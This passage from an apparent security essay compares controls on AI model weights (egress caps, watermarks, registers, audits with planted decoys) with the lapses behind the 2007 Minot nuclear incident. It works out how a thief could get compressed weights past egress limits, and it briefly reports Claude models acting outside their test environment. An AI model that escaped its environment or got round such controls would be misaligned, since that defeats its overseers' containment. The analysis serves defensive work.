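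The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the legitimate outputs. That assumption is reasonable when researchers read answers and charts, but less so once AI agents do much of the research. Suppose 1,000 researchers each have agents that write 10 million tokens a day, or about 40 GB in total at four bytes per token. If a thief could secretly use a tenth of this capacity, they could move a 1 TB model, compressed to a sixteenth of its size, out of the enclave in 16 days. The thief would still have to get it out of the wider network, but the cap would no longer be enough by itself.

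These figures may help explain why the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed about rate limits. These limits look very strong to someone thinking of a closed research system, but weak to someone thinking of a popular service that sends video. The experts also had room to disagree about how small a stolen model could be. Brown and colleagues point out that RAND had already found much uncertainty about the effective size of weights, and their own result reduces the useful size further.

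To narrow the gap, the paper suggests that a public service separate the machines that hold a language model's weights from those that produce the final images, voice and video. The machines with the weights then send only text, so they can have a much lower limit. The paper also suggests compressing the model's answers before they leave, so that legitimate users need less capacity. It credits this idea to a 2024 proposal by Greenblatt.

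None of this stops someone from carrying weights out on a portable drive. Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker has to use the network, so physical searches and two-person rules have to guard against this kind of theft.

### What Anthropic says it has deployed

In its May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic listed egress bandwidth controls and two-party authorisation among its security measures. In its announcement, as quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, the company explained that limiting outgoing traffic turns the size of the weights into a security advantage. Compressing the weights reduces that advantage but does not remove it.

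The February 2026 report claims only that the limits make the theft of several terabytes slower and easier to detect. It also describes central logging with automatic alerts for unusual activity. Anthropic doesn't give the limit in bits per second, so outsiders can't repeat the calculations above for its systems. The secrecy is understandable, since a thief who knew the figure would know how slowly to work. According to ai.rud.is, the company listed ten controls again in August but redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so the egress limits may or may not be among them.

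Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that on 30 July the company reported three incidents in which Claude models acted outside their test environment. A model can do this over the internet while its weights stay on the developer's servers, so such an incident is not in itself a loss of weights.

### Forensic watermarks

If the developer gives each of its 12 copies a different forensic watermark, it can tell which copy a leaked file came from. The watermark is a hidden mark made by changing some of the numbers in the weights very slightly. Separate encryption keys alone can't identify the source, because without watermarks the copies are identical once decrypted.

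Brown and colleagues tested a 128-bit mark, long enough to record a time and a data centre or server. Inserting it into one layer of a model took about a tenth of a second on a single AI chip. They then trained the model further, as a thief might do to adapt it. Fewer than 3% of the mark's bits came out wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message.

That is encouraging, but the test was narrow. The researchers assumed that other layers would behave like the one they used, and did not test whether someone could remove the mark on purpose, as a thief who knows about watermarks will try to do. Heavy compression could also damage the mark, because it discards the kind of fine detail that makes up the mark. The test of further training doesn't show whether a mark would survive the compression described in the same paper.

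Watermarks also make more work for the people who keep the register. Copies with different marks have different hashes, so each needs its own signature and its own hash in the register. When Heron 3 moves from Provider A to Provider B, software has to mark the new copy with its new location before computing the hash. Without the new mark, a leak from Provider B would look like a leak from Provider A.

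Even a perfect mark identifies only a site and a time. If 40 people had access to the server there, the developer still has to find out which of them took the file, or whose password an intruder used. But the developer would know which logs to read and which site to close, and would not have to suspect every provider.

A watermark is useful only after someone finds the stolen copy and can read its weights. If the thief publishes the file, the developer can download it and look for the watermark. A foreign intelligence service that runs the model on a closed network will not publish it, so the watermark could go unread for as long as the model is in use. Watermarks therefore help most with public leaks, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

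The same paper tested two ways of making theft harder, but they worked less well. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. The other method rearranges the weights at intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers found that an attacker could undo this with little effort for a single layer, although recovering a whole model seemed much harder. They considered watermarks the most promising of the three methods because they require few resources and work reasonably well.

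### How well the leading developers protect their weights

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the middle of RAND's five security levels. This is according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Reuters could not verify the report. If the report is right, the companies can stop most criminals but not a determined state.

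According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither was fully at SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and should be required to. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems.

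An outsider can miss good controls as well as bad ones, so the objection is fair, but Anthropic's own documents suggest about the same level. According to the February report, ASL-3 (a separate scale from RAND's SL3) protects weights against most non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders. It does not cover state attackers with new methods, or insiders who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, so a company that leaves out the ones closest to the weights probably falls a little short of it. For OpenAI, there is less evidence than the newspaper's sources and Rosen's opinion.

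Anthropic recommends a higher security standard for the industry than it has met itself. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reports that the company's safety policy recommends protection against insiders, including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said in August that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders and state attackers.

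The attackers are capable. The same Reuters story cites a New York Times report that hackers tied to China are suspected of using an AI tool to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks at the CIA and FBI. AI can also help people find weaknesses in the developers' own systems. In September, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reported a break-in that was part of a bug-hunting programme. A flaw in a chat service does not necessarily give access to the weights, but it shows that attackers can get into a developer's systems through its own products. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have responded partly by hiring from US intelligence to counter foreign spies.

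Anthropic expects the problem to get harder. According to a summary of its reasons on ai.rud.is, new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, and attackers are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as developers close the easier routes to a model without safeguards, for example by checking customers' identities and making it harder to train a copy from the model's answers.

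## Inspection, routine shortcuts and who answers for the record

Caps on outgoing data and searches for stray copies protect a model only while staff keep them working as intended. The Air Force's written procedures in 2007 included good checks, but crews had been shortening those checks for years and inspectors had not objected.

### How the checks wore down

According to the Defense Science Board, the crew that hooked up the armed pylon early at Minot was following normal practice. Crews had got used to checking and towing at the same time to avoid waiting for the 45-minute check to finish. People who repeat a check many times and always find what the schedule lists can easily come to see it as wasted time.

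Loosely written rules may have encouraged some crews to think that "verify" did not require looking inside the missile. The Defense Science Board's *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008) cites inspectors and crews who said Air Force manuals became less clear in the early 1990s, when the service replaced its regulations with "instructions". The new documents tended to state what people had to do but not how. A crew told to verify a payload could therefore inspect it with a flashlight or simply rely on the schedule.

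Attitudes had also changed since the Cold War, when crews kept armed bombers on alert, ready to take off. Most of the people handling bomber weapons in 2007 had never done this. They took weapons out of storage, loaded them, unloaded them and put them back, and according to the Board they had come to regard this as an exercise. One B-52 commander said, "The nuclear mission is all about procedures; the conventional mission is about operational results." Crews estimated that they spent 5% to 20% of their time on the nuclear mission.

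Crews were shortening several checks at once, and nobody was tracking how much protection was left. Each shortcut seemed safe because there were other checks. The tow crew could start early because the breakout crew was looking at the missiles, and the bases could drop the signed custody form because the weapons were not leaving.

### Why the inspectors did not object

Every nuclear unit had to pass a surety inspection every 18 months. These inspections regularly covered the steps that failed at Minot: opening the storage shelter, towing, loading and acceptance by the aircrew. Yet the Board could not find one in which inspectors had questioned the missing custody form. Raaberg reviewed the inspection reports back to 1996 and told the Senate Armed Services Committee that nothing in them pointed to the failures of August 2007.

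One reason was that the Air Force scheduled surety inspections up to 18 months ahead, so commanders could pick their best people and equipment for the visit. Inspectors had arrived unannounced during the Cold War, but the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, led by James Schlesinger, found that inspections on a published schedule had almost entirely replaced these surprise visits. Units prepared hard for each inspection, stood down for a long period, and then began preparing for the next.

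A second kind of inspection tested whether a wing could get its bombers ready for nuclear war within a time limit. The bomber wings had no such inspections between 1992 and 1996. Afterwards they had one every 36 months instead of every 18, and some of these inspections required only one aircraft. To fill the gap, inspectors added loading exercises to the surety inspections, but without the time limit. Crews at Minot skipped steps to save time, so an untimed inspection gave them little reason to take their usual shortcuts.

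Inspection results remained generous even after the flight. Between September 2007 and April 2008, Air Force units passed 20 of 21 inspections, a result the Board would have found hard to believe even when attention to nuclear weapons was at its height. Inspectors from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a separate part of the Defense Department, took part and judged five of the units unsatisfactory, which would have made the pass rate 76% instead of 95%. But the Air Force team set the official rating, and senior defence officials did not review the agency's reports.

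### A few careless airmen or a long decline

At the Senate hearing in February 2008, Lieutenant General Darnell blamed a breakdown of leadership and discipline among "a small group of airmen" at the two bases. He said an internal Air Force review had found the service's policies and procedures sound. Raaberg estimated that about 25 people had failed in some duty, roughly 10 in handling the missiles and the rest in scheduling.

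General Welch, speaking for the Defense Science Board, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the misloading had three levels of cause: crews had not followed procedures, too few senior officials worked full-time on nuclear weapons, and people in the nuclear forces believed that the country no longer valued their work. The Board had found that in 1990 a four-star general commanded the Air Force's bombers and missiles. By 2007 a colonel was the highest-ranking member of the operations staff at Air Force headquarters who worked mainly on nuclear matters day to day. Official advisers had warned in 1995, 1998 and 2006 that attention to nuclear weapons was declining, but their warnings had little lasting effect.

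Darnell's written statement also named a declining focus on the nuclear bomber mission as a root cause, so the two sides were closer than his spoken remarks suggest. Senator John Warner still thought the two explanations, an isolated error by a few airmen and a long decay of discipline, were "at odds with each other."

Some evidence favours the Air Force's first account. The ground crew at Barksdale served in the same institution, after the same years of neglect, yet still looked inside the missiles. However, the Board found that other crews were confused about the same procedures, and a crew is not solely responsible for a fault that inspectors repeatedly overlook. The long decline left many checks weak at once, and they all failed on this flight because of choices that particular people made.

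Raaberg saw a decline among Minot's bomber crews, who divided their time between nuclear and conventional work, but no similar decline in the missile wing, which had only a nuclear mission. This suggests that divided attention did more harm than the end of the Cold War itself. The Taiwan shipment is a reason for caution about that inference, because it began at a missile base.

Welch's third level of cause calls for more caution than his first. The Board included several retired generals and admirals, and people who have spent their careers around nuclear weapons may readily conclude that the country undervalues those weapons. The Board's findings about tow crews and checklists are easier to trust because they came from interviews with the people doing the work.

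### Discipline and reorganisation

The Air Force removed seven leaders, including the commander of Minot's bomb wing and two group commanders, one from each base. It also decertified 65 airmen, which barred them from nuclear duties. Darnell told the Senate that the initial figure was 90, and that the Air Force restored some of them after Raaberg found they had not been involved. Thirteen people were punished under military law.

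Minot's bomb wing lost its certification, and staff from Barksdale temporarily looked after its weapons. In December 2007 the wing failed an inspection to regain its certification. It passed in March 2008, but in May it failed a full inspection because of weaknesses in security, though it passed the other nine areas. It kept its certification and passed a follow-up in August. The failures could mean that Minot was slow to improve, that inspectors were stricter there than elsewhere, or, given how easily other units were passing, both.

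After the Air Force's two leaders resigned in June 2008, Schlesinger's task force reported that no senior Air Force leader "owns" the nuclear mission. It recommended turning the service's space command into a strategic command with all the bombers and nuclear missiles. The Air Force instead created Global Strike Command in August 2009 for its nuclear bombers and missiles.

The Defense Science Board's *Independent Assessment of the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2011) found that nearly everyone in the nuclear units welcomed the new command. They also noticed that a three-star general led it, while four-star generals led almost all comparable commands. (A four-star general now leads it.) But responsibility was still divided at the bases, because Air Force Materiel Command ran weapons storage and maintenance. The Board saw no conflict between the two commands in practice, but it wanted storage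 returned to the wings because a wing commander could not properly answer for a nuclear mission without being accountable for the weapons.

### When inspections became the problem

The Air Force had once inspected too gently, but by 2010 it was inspecting too much. The Board listed ten kinds of inspection and evaluation. Two were meant to be visits by headquarters staff to help a unit, but had become inspections held six months before the official one. Several commanders thought headquarters used these visits to avoid the embarrassment of a unit failing. Kristensen noted in *Defense Science Board* that in Europe 80 to 90 inspectors might examine a unit of fewer than 150 people, and that units had too little time left to correct the faults inspectors found.

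The Board accepted that the intense inspections had worked at first, and put the risk of another unauthorised transfer near zero for as long as leaders paid attention. It based this judgement on visits and interviews, and Kristensen regretted that the report did not show how units' inspection grades had changed. But the Board thought that continued inspection at this level made crews feel their leaders did not trust them, and encouraged commanders to focus on pleasing inspectors. Crews were also frustrated that old equipment problems remained. One sergeant complained that headquarters had spent two years "admiring problems" that the crews had put up with for a decade.

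In 2008 the Defense Science Board recommended a surety inspection and a readiness inspection every 18 months. It repeated this recommendation in 2011, with extra visits only after a failure or a clearly worsening trend. The Air Force had added many other inspections in between. The Board's *Air Force Nuclear Enterprise Follow-on Review*, for which information gathering ended in December 2012, described the force as professional and disciplined. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bottom Line*, the review also reported improvements in the inspection system and in morale.

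In *The Minot Investigations*, Kristensen argued that the second report by Schlesinger's task force had moved from fixing faults to promoting nuclear weapons. For example, the report called for a successor to the nuclear version of the Tomahawk cruise missile, a recommendation unrelated to how crews check pylons. He partly blamed Gates's instructions, which asked the group both to examine custody and to strengthen confidence in the nuclear deterrent. His criticism does not undermine the inventory reforms in the group's first report, which dealt directly with lost parts.

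Kristensen thought instead that attention had faded because nuclear weapons were no longer central to American security, so the investigators should have asked which parts of the mission the country still needed. A developer could similarly ask which copies it still needs of an old model that nobody wants to guard. Deleting most of them may be easier than reviving the staff's interest.

### The same habits around a weight register

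Developers publish little about how their staff use weight registers in practice. RAND lists researchers' temporary copies among those that companies forget, but the rest of what follows is inferred from what happened at Minot.

Suppose an engineer copies Heron 3 to a spare disk to investigate a fault and deletes the copy the same afternoon. Registering it would take ten minutes and seem pointless. After a few months, nobody registers copies they expect to keep for less than a day. Then an engineer goes on holiday before deleting one, and an unregistered copy stays on the disk. The Air Force made a similar exception when it dropped the custody form for weapons that were not supposed to leave the base.

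Shared credentials are another likely shortcut. If six people on the night shift use one account, they save time when a service breaks, but the log shows only that the account opened the weights. Even if the register lists a custodian for the copy, nobody can tell which of the six used it.

Emergency exceptions may be the hardest shortcuts to refuse, because doing so can keep a service offline. An engineer might ask to skip the hash check on arrival or to release a key to a machine that has failed attestation. Each request may be reasonable, but an exception without an end date becomes routine. Anthropic's eleven-month lapse in its misuse filters shows how long a disabled safeguard can go unnoticed. A developer could have every exception expire after 24 hours unless a second person renews it.

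The instructions also need to define "verify" as reading the stored file and computing its hash. The time this takes provides a simple test. At 2 GB per second, a 2 TB file needs

2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 2 × 10⁹ bytes per second = 1,000 seconds

or about 17 minutes. If the log shows that a check on that machine took two seconds, the software probably looked up an old result. The same test would have worked at Minot, where the armed pylon left its shelter 23 minutes after the team opened the door, about half the time that a proper check took.

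### An audit with planted errors

To see ordinary habits, auditors should arrive without warning the team that keeps the register. They can start by choosing entries at random and reading the files on the listed devices. If 5% of the entries in a large register are wrong, a sample of 59 will include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%

If only one entry in 1,000 is wrong, the same sample has a 6% chance of finding it. A sample this size will therefore usually reveal careless record-keeping but miss a single mistake.

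The auditors also have to work in the other direction, by choosing machines at random and looking for weights that are not in the register. Suppose that a company has 10,000 servers, five of which each hold a stray copy, and the auditors search 200. Each stray copy has a 2% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of finding any is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

The developer therefore needs software that searches every server, and the auditors need to test it. They can plant errors and see which ones the staff or the software catch.

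| Planted error | Check it tests |
|---|---|
| Decoy file with Heron 3's layers and dimensions on an unlisted server | Search for stray copies |
| Register entry for a copy that does not exist | Regular check of registered devices |
| Recorded deletion of a decoy that is still on its disk | Reading of the disk after a wipe |
| Transfer request for a test model, with a decoy marked as restricted attached | Every check from approval to arrival |

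The decoys should contain random numbers, never real weights, because a forgotten decoy would otherwise be an untracked copy of the weights. Someone outside the team also needs a sealed list of the decoys, so that the developer does not shut down its service over an entry its own auditors invented. Los Alamos halted work over the two disks that never existed.

The planted transfer most closely resembles what happened at Minot. A decoy that travels the whole route shows whether the second check still works after the first has failed. Testing each check separately cannot show whether they all rely on the same mistaken information. Schlesinger's task force complained that Air Force inspectors had divided the nuclear mission into pieces and no longer tested it from beginning to end.

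Planted errors also give a rough estimate of what the staff are missing. Suppose that they find eight of ten planted errors and four real ones. If they find real errors at the same rate, the number of real errors is about

4 ÷ 0.8 = 5

so one probably remains. Ten plants are too few for much confidence, since a result of eight is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The estimate will also be too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. A developer can plant a few each month and combine the results, which takes up much less of the staff's time than repeated visits by large teams.

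Auditors should not be the main source of information about the register. The Board argued that a unit's commander should understand its condition best, and that the system has failed if senior commanders rely mainly on inspectors. It also wanted inspectors to stop teaching the units they were grading, because doing both can produce misplaced sympathy. A developer should therefore make one executive responsible for the accuracy of the whole register and have auditors report to someone else. Otherwise the serving team, the security team and the cloud provider may each maintain part of the record while nobody answers for all of it.

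### Who can inspect from outside

A developer's internal auditors can have access to every system the developer owns, but they need a cloud provider's cooperation to examine the provider's buildings and disks. They also work for the company they are auditing, so they may find it hard to report that the chief executive has ordered an exception.

The EU's Code of Practice asks its signatories to keep a registry of weights and provides for independent outside reviews of their security. Outside reviewers risk less than insiders by giving a bad grade, although the developer usually pays them and decides what they can see. They could easily confirm that a registry exists without inspecting any servers. A review would be more useful if they chose which machines to inspect and planted some errors.

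The Board wanted the Defense Threat Reduction Agency to stop inspecting the same units alongside the Air Force and instead grade the Air Force's inspectors and report the results to senior leaders. Outside reviewers could likewise test an AI developer's internal auditors by giving them a system with errors that only the reviewers know about. Fewer outsiders would then need access to the weights, which would reduce the risk of theft.

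The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its availability in the EU and fine the company. It could therefore ask a developer to produce its register and explain how staff check it. But the register shows only what the developer has recorded, and evaluating a model's answers shows only what it can do, so someone would still have to search the storage to find a forgotten copy on a test server.

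Inspection would be harder still under an international agreement, because each government would have to convince a rival. Keeping a model's weights at a few known sites, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests, would give inspectors fewer buildings to watch. But they would need evidence that the list of sites is complete, which they couldn't get by visiting only the listed sites.

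Inspectors who get close enough to read the weights might copy them. One way to reduce this risk would be a sealed device that computes the hash of a stored file and displays only the result. The host would need to be sure that the device keeps no copy, and the inspectors would need to be sure that it reads the real file instead of repeating an expected answer. If the agreement also required a developer to delete a model, the inspectors would face the unsolved problem of verifying deletion, which Barnett describes.

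None of these inspectors can currently see a copy on an undeclared machine, a decrypted copy that a provider's employee has taken home, or a stolen copy that a foreign intelligence service is running on a closed network.
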